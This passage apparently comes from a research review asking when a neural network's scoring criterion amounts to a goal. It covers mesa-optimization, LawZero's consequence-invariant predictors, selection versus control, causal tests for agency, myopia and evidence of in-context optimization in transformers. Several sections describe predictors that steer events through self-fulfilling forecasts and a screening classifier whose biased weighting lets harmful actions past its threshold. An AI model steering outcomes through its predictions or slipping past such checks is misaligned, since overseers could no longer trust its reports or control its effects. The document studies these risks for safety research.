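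The weighted rule fails the symmetry test. In the coin case, giving heads double weight raises the forecast for heads from 0.630 to 0.773. If the coin instead lands tails 8 times in 10 and the mint's bent coins favor tails, the same rule gives tails only 0.460. The squared prior gives 0.523 to heads in the first case and to tails in the second.

This distortion is hard to see as a preference for infection. The loss is zero when a patient is certainly infected and the classifier reports 1, and also when a patient is certainly healthy and the classifier reports 0. The weight therefore ranks combinations of the classifier's report and the patient's actual condition, without ranking a world with more infections above or below a world with fewer.

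The distortion makes more sense as a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. A doctor who thinks a missed infection is twice as bad as a false alarm should treat a patient when 2p is greater than 1 − p, which happens when p is above one third. The weighted classifier's output passes 0.5 at that point, so a doctor who treats whenever the output is above 0.5 will act in line with that judgment. But someone may mistake the output for a probability. If the doctor applies a threshold of one third to the weighted output, they will treat every patient with p above 0.2, as if a missed infection were four times as bad as a false alarm.

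The same report could also come from a false belief. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients with these test results are infected, and a clerk accidentally copies every infected patient's record. The file now has 1,300 records, and 600 of them, or 0.46, show an infection. Ordinary training on this file therefore has the same optimum as training on the original file with infections weighted double. A statistician who believed that half of all infections went unrecorded would also correct 0.3 to 0.46, and the correction would be right if the belief were true.

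More data can rule out some of these explanations. If a network merely started with too high an estimate of the infection rate, its report would approach 0.3 as accurate records accumulated. A double weight would keep the report at 0.46 however many records there were. The statistician's report would also stay at 0.46, because what the records omit can't be inferred from them. Only outside information, such as a test of the whole population, would change the statistician's mind.

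The cost reading seems best for the case Fornasiere and colleagues describe, in which someone adds the weight deliberately. But the cost then belongs to the developers. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the weight is part of the base objective, and a classifier that maps test results directly to 0.46 need not represent it anywhere. The example shows that equal weights keep a classifier from tilting its reports toward one class, but not that a tilted classifier prefers one outcome to another.

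A tilt in how a network weighs hypotheses can be dangerous even if it expresses no preference about the world. Suppose a classifier that screens for harmful actions has no preference for harm but gives the hypothesis of harm half its proper weight. It would report a 0.18 chance of harm for an action whose true chance was 0.3, and a rule that blocked anything above 0.2 would let the action through.

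### Direction of fit

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from preferences by their direction of fit. People should revise their beliefs to match the world, whereas they try to change the world to match their preferences. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the man has made a mistake in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

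Michael Smith, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), explained the difference between belief and desire in terms of dispositions. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when a person perceives that it isn't so, while a desire for it tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about.

The probabilities that a network assigns to hypotheses behave like beliefs on Smith's test. Under Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin is fair falls as the tosses keep coming out mostly heads, and nothing in the computation tends to make the coin fair. The scoring criterion resembles a desire in one respect, because the network keeps multiplying prior by likelihood whatever the coin does. But no state of the coin would satisfy this rule. It is a way of changing beliefs, and Smith's test doesn't classify it as either a belief or a desire.

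Lloyd Humberstone's *Direction of Fit* (1992) gives more support to the broad view of goals. It explains belief partly by a background intention not to hold the belief if it is false. A search over hypotheses has something similar, since it continues until the network holds a hypothesis that scores well. One could call this an aim, but it concerns the network's own state, and the network can achieve it by changing hypotheses without affecting the coin. Humberstone's account also seems demanding, since infants presumably have beliefs without intentions about them, and the same may be true of networks.

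In 2001, David Sobel and David Copp objected to Smith's account on the grounds that some beliefs survive contrary perceptions and some desires don't. A fan may stop wanting a team to win once it starts losing, for example. A network can also keep favoring a hypothesis against the evidence. One that raised its priors to the tenth power would need about 114 tosses, with 80% of them heads, before it stopped favoring "fair", while one that followed Bayes' rule would need about 11. But the first network would be no more disposed than the second to bend a coin. Whether a criterion is a preference about the world depends more on the disposition to bring something about than on persistence.

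Another objection is that a state can have both directions of fit. Ruth Millikan argued in 1995 that some simple representations both describe and direct, as a bee's dance does when it shows where nectar is and sends other bees there. A published price forecast can also do both if traders act on it. Training may have shaped the forecast only to describe the price, but the forecast now moves the price. If several forecasts would each come true once published, accuracy doesn't determine which one to publish.

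### Consequence invariance

LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He could make his prediction come true by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. A network rewarded in training for forecasts that came true after publication could learn to do something similar.

The proposed safeguard is consequence invariance, which requires that no training update depend on the effects a prediction has once someone uses it. Bengio and colleagues apply it to the objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the network. None of these may favor a version because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying it. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out deploying several versions for a month and keeping the one whose forecasts came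 true most often, because those forecasts might have come true by influencing events.

The network may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. A LawZero footnote therefore defines "cares" too broadly when it says that a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in some way. If someone asks the Predictor how the market would respond to its forecast, its answer ought to depend on the consequences of the forecast. LawZero needs to exclude only systems that choose an answer for the sake of its consequences.

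Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. It uses relabelings of future events, written σ, that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. For a coin known to be fair, one such relabeling swaps heads and tails on every future toss. The definition has separate conditions for three things:

- A predictor Q is invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every relabeling, where x is the context of the query and y is the statement in question.
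- An objective is invariant if it gives a predictor and its relabeled version the same value.
- A training process is invariant if an update from one predictor to another is exactly as likely as the update between their relabeled versions.

The invariance requirement applies to the objective and the training process but not to the trained network, because networks make lopsided errors and will almost certainly violate it when training starts. The Bayesian posterior satisfies the requirement, but so does a useless predictor that gives every query the same probability.

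Their main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line each turn. The chance that it moves right equals the published forecast that it will, as long as the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75, so any forecast in that range is accurate. Left and right are otherwise symmetric. An invariant predictor that forecasts "right" with probability 0.7 at position −3 must therefore forecast "right" with probability 0.3 at position 3. A predictor that steered the marker toward position 5 would have to favor "right" at both positions, so it can't be invariant.

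But a predictor that steered the marker toward position 0 would pass the invariance test, since it would favor "right" at −3 and "left" at 3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Even an invariant predictor can steer events toward a target that the symmetry leaves in place. If the marker started at a random point on a circle, no position would be special, so invariance would rule out steering toward any of them.

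The distinction between a training process and its product matters for scoring criteria too. Training on a fixed set of coin problems with equal priors can produce a network that squares the prior, although no update depends on its forecasts' effects on the world. Training the classifier with the double weight also meets the requirement that no update depend on a prediction's effects, because the weight depends only on the labels in the file. Yet according to Fornasiere and colleagues, that classifier has a preference.

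Bengio and colleagues rule out the double weight with a separate requirement, that the Bayesian posterior be the only minimum of the training objective. Together, the two requirements describe how training proceeds and where perfect training would end. Real training stops short of that point. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that an optimizer with its own goals could arise inside the network without any reward for it, and they reply with a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the paper, LawZero says the safety case rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

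## The view that it depends on what the score controls

Hubinger would call the coin network's criterion a goal, but LawZero would not. On a third view, whether it is a goal depends on more than the formula, because one system could use the formula to sort an old file while another used it in a way that steers events.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski drew a similar distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), a reply to *Risks from Learned Optimization*. He argued that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process, such as the search algorithm simulated annealing, can try options one after another and evaluate each, and only the final choice counts. A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to adjust its course, but it can't fly a hundred paths and keep the best, and each turn limits the turns it can make next.

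Measuring how much a selection process achieves is easier than measuring how much a missile does. One can list the options and compare the chosen one with a random one, and by this measure choosing one of 1,024 hypotheses comes to ten bits. For a missile, one has to imagine the paths it didn't take, and its target may not be written down anywhere inside it.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues counted only selection as optimization, which Demski thought left out some powerful systems. A plant has no explicit target, but it behaves like a very elaborate thermostat and achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings. A guided missile might contain a simple model of where its target is but steer by formula, without any search, so it would have no goal under their definition, though Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work. A chess program is a control process because every move counts,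 but it picks each move by evaluating many possible moves, which is selection. Demski considers this the best known way to build a powerful controller. He finds such a program clearly agent-like, but he thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before that stage.

Demski looked for a single feature that would separate selection from control and found a counterexample each time. Perfect feedback doesn't separate them, since a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Neither does the rule that in selection one choice doesn't affect the next. A gambler facing slot machines with fixed odds satisfies that rule, but every pull costs or pays real money, so Demski calls this control. The idea that selection happens offline and control happens live worked best, but natural selection happens live. He came to suspect that the distinction may describe two ways of analyzing a system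 as much as two kinds of system.

A network that ranks hypotheses is a clear case of selection. It can score its candidates in any order, scoring "fair" doesn't change the score of "0.8 heads", and only the final ranking matters. Seen from outside, it gives one forecast per query and can't take it back, so one could also analyze it as a controller. But if the ten tosses have already been recorded, the network can't change them.

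The search itself may contain a controller. When there are too many hypotheses to score, something has to decide which to score next, and each evaluation takes computing time. Demski calls this "controller-style smarts". The controller acts on the network's own computation, and its target is to find a high-scoring hypothesis quickly. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues worry that a predictor might come to treat the rest of the world as a computing resource, which in effect means that this controller could come to control things outside the network.

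Some networks keep improving at a task after training has stopped changing their weights. In 2020 Demski first took this as significant evidence that trained networks commonly contain optimizers. He later revised that to a small amount of evidence, though he still expected such problems to be frequent. He illustrated his doubts with weather prediction. A predictor with a model in which rain comes in streaks will predict more rain after one wet day, which looks like learning from a single example but only requires a good model of weather. If the patterns keep shifting, the best model begins to resemble a general learning algorithm, and Demski found no sharp line between the two.

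In a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he argues that a network with an internal search and a network that steers without one are equally concerning if they are equally effective. By that standard, a hypothesis ranker that searches hard but affects nothing is less concerning than a controller that affects a lot without searching.

### Searching in a map and in the territory

John Wentworth thought the important difference was where the options are. In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), he describes someone looking through a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. With a balance scale, they can compare each rock with the reference and with the best rock so far, which is a search in the territory. Or they can weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and run the same comparisons on the numbers. That is a search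 in a map, and it requires an extra step at the end, going back to the pile to find the rock.

The algorithm is the same in both cases, so looking at it alone won't show which kind of search is happening. According to Wentworth, a map takes effort to make but can be reused for tasks its maker didn't have in mind, while a search in the territory doesn't depend on the map being right.

Wentworth's distinction agrees with Demski's on most examples. They differ on evolution, which Demski counts as selection, while Wentworth points out that it searches only the organisms that exist, never the whole space of DNA sequences. The search with the balance scale is also hard to classify. Wentworth groups his examples of search in the territory with controllers, but all the rocks are available to compare and rejecting one does not damage it, which sounds like selection.

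A network that ranks hypotheses searches within an internal model, and its options are also models, since each hypothesis is a small model of the coin. A planner still has to carry out the plan it finds, but this network has no comparable step after its search.

One reader objected that a spreadsheet is physical too, so the two searches differ only in where they store information. That seems right, but where a search stores information affects what it can disturb. A hypothesis ranker could also search in the world itself, by announcing a hypothesis, waiting to see how well it did, and then announcing another.

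### A causal test for agents

Kenton and colleagues offer a way to tell these cases apart by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, and if it chooses left, 0.30. If the experimenters move the cheese to the left nine times in ten and let the mouse learn this over many trials, the probabilities swap and the mouse starts choosing left. It would also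 switch to choosing left if, instead, the ice began to send it the wrong way more than half the time.

To find out what the mouse's goal is, the experimenters remove some of the causal links. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. If the mouse's choice has no effect, it also stops responding to where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues call a variable a utility if the system responds to changes in how that variable works, even when the variable affects nothing further, and stops responding once the system's choice has no effects.

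### Two systems with the same criterion

Suppose two systems rank the hypotheses "fair" and "0.8 heads" by prior times likelihood. The archive system scores both on a record of 1,000 tosses made last year, 800 of them heads. The publishing system displays each hypothesis on a public board during a separate set of 1,000 new tosses, scores it on those tosses, and then keeps the higher-scoring one on display. A statistician would want to score both hypotheses on the same tosses, but the two systems use the same formula. An operator who reads the board can use a magnet to influence the tosses.

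With this many tosses the prior hardly matters, so the hypothesis with the lower average log loss wins. "0.8 heads" has a loss of 0.500 per toss on a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and 0.916 on a fair coin. "Fair" has a loss of 0.693 on any coin.

| What the operator does | Archive system chooses | Publishing system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the coin land heads 80% of the time only while the board shows "0.8 heads" | "0.8 heads" | "0.8 heads" (0.500 against 0.693) |
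| Does so only while the board shows "fair" | "0.8 heads" | "fair" (0.693 against 0.916) |
| Ignores the board and leaves the coin fair | "0.8 heads" | "fair" (0.693 against 0.916) |

The publishing system is an agent on Kenton and colleagues' definition because its choice changes when the effect of the board on the coin changes. Its utility is its score. If someone removed the likelihood from the formula, the system would rank hypotheses by the prior alone and show "fair" whatever the operator did. It responds to what happens to the coin only because the coin affects the score. It has no preference for heads, since with a magnet that favored tails and a rival hypothesis of "0.8 tails", it would choose tails.

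The archive system can also respond to the world. If someone gives it a new file of tosses from a fair coin, it will choose "fair". But Kenton and colleagues count a response as a decision only if it disappears when the choice has no effects, and the system would still choose "fair" if nobody could read its ranking. Their definition therefore distinguishes learning that the coin has changed from choosing a hypothesis because of how that choice will affect the coin.

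However, the archive system looks more like an agent if one examines its internal workings. Given a record of 16 heads in 20 tosses, its selection step picks "0.8 heads" when the score is prior times likelihood, but "fair" when the formula is rewritten to square the prior. If the score no longer depended on which hypothesis the step picked, rewriting the formula would make no difference. By the same procedure, the selection step is making a decision and the score is its utility, which is close to Hubinger's view. The choice affects the score through arithmetic on a closed file in the archive system, and through an operator, a magnet and a coin in the publishing system.

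Whether the criterion counts as a goal thus depends on which variables the diagram includes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises this as a general objection to such measures, arguing that they show only how well a formal model fits a system. The objection applies here, but the two diagrams are compatible. One represents a search that maximizes a number inside the network, and the other is used to test whether that search affects anything outside it. A more practical difficulty is that Kenton and colleagues prove their method correct only when agents respond optimally to every change and experimenters can make any change they like. A toy coin example can meet those conditions, but a large network probably can't.

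### The network, its training, or both

Kenton and colleagues also consider what counts as part of the agent. If someone rewires a heater to cool the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. Similarly, most networks trained by reinforcement learning are not agents once their weights are frozen, but the training process is.

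The same goes for the publishing system. If its network reads past scores from its input and ranks the hypotheses again each time, the network itself adapts. If training does the scoring and adjusts the weights, the agent is the network plus its training. If the network were trained with an operator who copied the board and then frozen, it would keep showing "0.8 heads" even after the operator reversed the arrangement. It would no longer adapt, but it would still keep the magnet on as long as the operator kept copying. A network that fails the test may therefore still affect the world in the way that training reinforced. Kenton and colleagues think the creation process should often be included when detecting goal-directed behavior.

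The data in a closed file can still reflect the system's earlier influence. One proposal is to reward recommendation systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts rather than for real clicks, so that they have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past data about users. If users reacted differently to recommendations, the data would be different, and so would the model and the recommendations. The archive system would be in this position if its file came from tosses the operator made while reading its earlier rankings.

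Kenton and colleagues also analyze a scorer that is rewarded only for accuracy. In actor-critic learning, the critic estimates the reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic's objective is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the critic's estimate for the action taken. Because the actor chooses by the critic's estimates, the two together steer toward reward. A diagram that treats the critic as the only agent seems reasonable but misses this, since it implies that the critic has no incentive to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, though they consider a simpler diagram, which treats the pair as one agent, to be equally accurate.

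### Myopia

Demski suggested in 2020 that a truly myopic question-answering system, one whose criterion scores only the present answer, isn't steering the world in a bad direction, even if it is misaligned. But he wasn't sure how to define "totally myopic", and in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* he says there may be several reasonable definitions.

At least two definitions give different results in the coin case. Under a strict definition, the system scores its present answer against facts that are already settled, as the archive system does. Under a looser one, it scores only its present answer, but against what happens afterwards. The publishing system can meet the looser definition, since it never gives up accuracy on one answer to improve another, and it still chooses the hypothesis that switches the magnet on.

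The looser definition does rule out accepting a higher loss now to get a lower one later. Suppose the operator reacts a day late, so if the board shows "0.8 heads", the coin lands heads 80% of the time from the next day on. A system that minimizes its total loss over three days shows "0.8 heads" at once. Its loss per toss is 0.916 on the first day and 0.500 on each of the next two, a total of 1.917, compared with 2.079 for showing "fair" throughout. Over two days, showing "0.8 heads" would be worse, at 1.417 against 1.386. A myopic system compares only the first day's losses, 0.916 for "0.8 heads" and 0.693 for "fair", so it shows "fair" and the magnet stays off.

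A strictly myopic criterion can't be a goal in any worrying sense, because no answer it could rank highest would change the facts it scores. A loosely myopic one can be a weak goal, and the harm it could do depends on how much can happen between an answer and its score.

LawZero's distinction between predicting an agent and being one also applies to myopic predictors. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, a proposal for building systems that people can correct, says that predictors don't seem to seek goals themselves, even when they write out a goal-seeker's plans, and that it is crucial to ensure they don't.

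### Goals and beliefs as formal objects

Levine (2026) defines some of these ideas formally. A belief is a probability distribution over hidden states of the world, which the agent updates as observations arrive. A goal can be a utility function over whole courses of events or, as in active inference, a distribution over observations. The two kinds of goal are closely related, since the logarithm of the goal distribution can serve as a utility function, but active inference also gives a bonus to policies that will teach the agent something.

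A hypothesis ranker has a belief in this sense, but it needs neither a utility function nor a goal distribution. Levine's formula for updating beliefs shows how little would have to change for it to start steering. The quantity to minimize, called variational free energy, is

F = KL(q ‖ posterior) − ln P(x)

where q is the belief, x is the observation, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For eight heads in ten tosses of a coin from the mint, P(x) is 0.00155, so the last term is 6.47. With the correct belief, 0.567 for "fair", the divergence is zero and F is 6.47. With the squared prior's belief, 0.922, F is 6.78. The ranker can remove the extra 0.31 by changing its mind, but it can do nothing about the 6.47 because the tosses are over. If it could influence tosses still to come, it could also lower F by making them more predictable. Levine describes the extreme case, in which an agent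 that merely minimizes surprise by its own predictions would look for a dark, quiet room.

He also presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the researchers behind the causal test, which links goals to beliefs. Roughly, if an agent does nearly as well as possible however experimenters alter its surroundings, then experimenters who know its utility function can recover an approximate causal model of those surroundings from its choices. For example, suppose a hidden condition determines which of two treatments can work, and experimenters set how often it is present. If the agent switches to the first treatment once more than a quarter of patients have the condition, it is acting as if that treatment is three times as effective as the other, each in the patients it can help. So an agent that does very well on the causal test must have good beliefs. The converse doesn't hold,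 because a system could have an accurate causal model without pursuing anything.

Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) suggests thinking of a goal as a model of how one wants the world to be, the same kind of thing as a model of how the world is. A utility function assigns every possible world a number, usually based on simple features. Someone building a great cathedral instead has a detailed idea of one result and keeps working toward it, without being able to say how much worse each alternative would be. Ngo compares this to Demski's control, since a rocket fixed on a target corrects its course without calculating how bad each miss would be. He calls the idea "fairly inchoate" and says he doesn't know what a world-model is.

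If Ngo is right, inspecting a representation such as "0.8 heads" might not show whether it is a belief about the coin or a goal for it. One would have to see whether the network revises the representation when the tosses disagree with it, or tries to change the tosses. A reader's comment on the post describes a predictor that acquires a goal without any change to how it predicts. The example is a decision transformer, a network that learns to predict recorded play, for example of Atari games. When told that the player eventually wins and asked what the player does next, it plays reasonably well. It has no utility function, and it doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to win.

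*Separating Prediction from Goal-Seeking* (March 2026), an informal post, suggests how people might mix prediction with goal-seeking. Someone who doesn't want to think through a bad future may find it easiest to rate that future as improbable, and so record a value judgment as a probability. A network that used one score both to weigh hypotheses and to decide which futures to explore could make the same mistake, and its criterion would then no longer treat heads and tails alike.

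## The view that networks rarely contain a separate criterion, and the experiments that test it

The views so far all assume that a network contains a score we could, in principle, identify. Some researchers doubt that training often produces one. They expect most networks to turn an input into an answer through many specialized steps, none of which compares the options and picks the best.

A forecaster for the mint's coins could work like this. The odds that a coin is bent start at 1 to 9. Each head multiplies them by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each tail by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. After h heads and t tails, the correct forecast for the next toss is therefore

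P(heads) = 0.5 + 0.3 × σ(−2.197 + 0.470h − 0.916t)

The three constants inside the brackets are the natural logarithms of 1/9, 1.6 and 0.4, and σ is the logistic function, which turns log odds into a probability. For eight heads and two tails, the formula gives 0.630. A small network could learn this formula, and it would never list hypotheses or choose between them. The prior would still be easy to find, because the constant −2.197 is the logarithm of the prior odds. Doubling that constant squares the prior odds and lowers the forecast to 0.523. A network that does no search can therefore still contain part of a criterion.

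### The cost of searching inside a network

One argument for expecting inner search is that a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post, replies that shortness matters mainly to human programmers, whose time is scarcer than the computer's. The shortest program for a task often wastes enormous amounts of computation. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. Gradient descent instead adjusts a network that uses a fixed amount of computation each time it runs. The post gives an example limit of 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Computation used to compare options can't also be used to run a better policy, so the post argues that a loose bundle of heuristics is more likely.

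That budget is tight but workable for ranking hypotheses. If each score takes four bytes, 25,000 scores fill the memory. A network that ranked a million hypotheses would need 40 rounds, and if each round took one step, it would have ten steps left for everything else. A network could easily score a few thousand hypotheses all at once. Plans are harder to evaluate this way, because the value of a move depends on the position that earlier moves produced. The argument from limited computation is therefore stronger against planning inside a network than against ranking hypotheses there.

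A further problem for transformers is that each layer has its own weights, so a network that needs the same scoring routine at ten depths has to learn it ten times (NicholasKees and janus, 2022). Their *Searching for Search* adds that transformers seem to find candidate answers in early layers and refine them in later ones. Again, having to relearn the routine is less of a problem for a network that scores all its hypotheses in one layer.

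The 2022 post allows for exceptions in domains with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where search may work better. Its argument also doesn't cover control in Demski's sense, which doesn't require comparing options.

John Wentworth objected that the post defined search too narrowly by requiring a system to evaluate many candidates. He defined a search procedure as one that accepts any problem from a broad class and returns something that scores well on it. People solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and evaluate few complete solutions. The post's author answered that Wentworth's definition would count Gauss–Jordan elimination, a direct method for solving linear equations, as a search, although it never evaluates a candidate. The formula for the mint's coins isn't a search under either definition, because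 it compares nothing and works for only one mint.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge draws a related distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out the best answer to each problem when the problem arrives, as a chess program does by exploring a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from problems to answers in advance and then applies it. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation but applying it takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses. Millidge counts almost all current machine learning as amortized.

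With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution, while an amortized one would only match the solutions in its training data more and more closely. Millidge gives the example of someone asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. The training data contained no such book, so a better model would only write a better imitation of people's current guesses.

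An amortized ranker has the same limitation. One constant in the formula above encodes the mint's prior. If the mint began to bend half its coins, the correct forecast after eight heads in ten tosses would be 0.762. A direct optimizer given the new prior would produce that forecast, but the network would still give 0.630. The amortized network's apparent criterion is a summary of which answers were right in training.

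*Learning Source Structure* (2026) reports this kind of division of labor inside transformers. Attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in the input, finds the past cases that match the present one and counts what followed them. A later part of the network maps the counts to a prediction, and the prior determines that map. In a coin experiment, a network trained with a prior on two possible coins learned a different map from one trained with a uniform prior over all possible biases. After eight heads in ten tosses, for example, the uniform prior gives a probability of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75, that the next toss is heads, while the two-coin prior gives 0.630.

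Millidge accepted that amortized training might still produce a direct optimizer, since solving a problem directly may be the best way to get the right answer. He thought a powerful one would be hard to build with a fixed number of layers and no loops, though he was unsure. He also noted that a language model can read the text it has already written, so a search could run across many passes through the network. Developers now train reasoning models to write long intermediate text before they answer, so a limit of 50 steps per pass no longer limits the whole system. Such a model can propose a hypothesis, test it and drop it in words, much as the program of Zhang and colleagues does. That makes search more plausible, but it doesn't show that any one quantity determines which hypotheses the model drops.

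### Splitting a network into an objective and a search

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner objects to a different assumption, that an agent is a search for plans that score well with a grader (a procedure that rates plans). Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, and they train it to look for plans that a grader rates highly for diamond production. If the training works, the AI cares about ratings and values diamonds only as a means of getting them. Turner is 95% confident that any such grader would give high ratings to some inputs unrelated to its purpose. He compares this with someone planning a fun evening, who may well choose the plan that feels best but whose aim is to have fun, not to find a highly rated plan.

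Scores for hypotheses have this weakness too. A search for high likelihood alone ends with a useless hypothesis that specifies the result of every toss. Turner's picture suggests that a well-trained forecaster would use likelihood as one influence among several, because training would have strengthened whatever computations led to good forecasts, whether or not they maximized an internal score.

Turner also describes the loss as a chisel that shapes the network and need not resemble the result. If he is right, a lopsided loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to have a lopsided preference. For example, the double weight on infections in the classifier's training affects its reports without the network having to represent that weight. But Turner's argument is largely about which motivations developers should aim for. It shows that the whole system need not be organized to maximize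 an internal score, and it doesn't rule out that training produces such a score.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject goal realism, the view that goals are more fundamental than behavior, as if a network had a slot for its goal and an engine that would pursue whatever was in the slot. They favor goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many heuristics that respond to different contexts, and that talk of goals is a way to classify the resulting behavior. They quote Millidge's argument that a fully separate goal is inefficient, because a network that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal and couldn't take shortcuts that suit only that goal.

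They argue that even a real inner score may be a poor guide to what a system does. In their example, a hospital's planning system asks a language model for N possible operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They compare the classifier's effect to a Bayesian update, with the plans the language model tends to propose as the prior. Picking the best of N independent proposals can make a plan at most N times as likely as it was under the language model alone. If the model proposes a plan once in a million times and N is 100, the system picks that plan at most once in ten thousand times.

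This bound also applies to a system that proposes and scores hypotheses, but it becomes useless as N grows. Belrose and Pope expect that, given very many proposals, the hospital system would find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff constantly clean the surgical room and never operate. They use the example to show that strong optimization of a simple inner score needn't produce clever scheming. That seems right, but such a plan would still leave patients who need surgery worse off.

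Their reductionism may also leave out something useful. They discuss Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at black dots, given that the dots around it are usually flies. They answer that the frog has no precise inner goal, and that what matters is how a system behaves in the situations it is likely to meet. The same puzzle can arise for a hypothesis ranker, since training on equal priors doesn't determine which power of the prior it uses. But if a network multiplies a power of the prior by the likelihood, that power is fixed in its weights and affects its forecasts as soon as the priors differ. A reductionist can therefore reduce the criterion to a fact about the mechanism instead of a pattern in behavior. The criterion predicts what the network will do outside its training data, although it isn't a goal for the coin.

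### Transformers that fit a model as they read

The arguments leave open whether training ever produces a computation that pursues an objective. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) provide the main evidence that it can in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained transformers only to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest task, each item is a list of numbers, and the next item is that list multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus a little noise. The researchers drew a new matrix for every sequence, so the networks couldn't do well by memorizing one. In effect, each candidate matrix is a hypothesis about the sequence.

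The natural score for a candidate Φ is its squared error on the sequence so far:

L(Φ) = Σ ½(next item − Φ × item)²

For example, suppose a sequence of single numbers begins 1, 2, 4. The candidate Φ = 0 has an error of ½(2)² + ½(4)² = 10, and Φ = 2 has an error of zero. Gradient descent starts from Φ = 0 and repeatedly moves in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With a step size of 0.1, the first three steps take Φ to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the error falls from 10 to 2.5, 0.625 and 0.156. The predicted next number is 4 after the first step, then 6, then 7, and it approaches 8.

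Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention, can carry out one such step. In the example, the layer multiplies each item by its successor, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the latest item and the step size. The result is (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) × 4 × 0.1, or 4, which is the prediction after one step. When the researchers trained one-layer networks of this kind, the networks learned this algorithm almost exactly, and the researchers could match the networks' outputs perfectly by adjusting the algorithm's step size and starting candidate.

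Deeper networks were harder to interpret. For six-layer linear networks, a formula with 16 parameters per attention head, one of the parallel attention units in a layer, could replace 3,200 learned parameters with almost no loss in performance. The researchers also trained linear probes, simple decoders that read a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes decoded the next item more accurately in deeper layers, as one would expect if each layer improved the fit. Standard transformers with 3 and 7 attention layers made almost the same errors as 3 and 7 steps of an algorithm that the researchers had designed and tuned for the best predictions, not to resemble the networks.

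They also compared this account with a simpler one, in which a network finds the most similar past items and copies what came next. Copying gets much worse as the items become longer lists, while least-squares fitting hardly does. When the lists were long enough, they could replace any one attention layer after the first in a trained network with a linear version, with little loss in performance. This fits the least-squares account better than the copying one.

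The learned procedure also caused errors on a task it didn't suit. After training, the researchers gave the networks regression problems made of unrelated pairs, each an input x and its label y. In training every item had predicted the next one, so the networks also treated each label as a clue to the following input. Ten pairs therefore produced nine false examples along with the ten real ones. Prediction errors rose briefly before they fell. Adding a learned separator between pairs improved the results considerably.

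These networks plausibly have a learned criterion that is separate from the loss, and it is purely predictive, with past items as its inputs. In the one-layer linear network, changing the sign of every past item changes the sign of the prediction, so the criterion favors neither high numbers nor low ones. When the procedure failed on the regression problems, it produced bad predictions.

It is less clear how separate the score is. The one-layer network computes only the step that reduces the error. It never calculates L(Φ) or compares Φ = 0 with Φ = 1, so it has no stored score. The 2022 post's author wrote in a comment that a network performing five steps of gradient descent before acting wouldn't be very "search-like", since most of the work would go into setting up the starting point and the error signal. Under the 2019 definition, whether these networks represent their objective explicitly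 depends on whether a formula for the objective's slope counts as an explicit representation.

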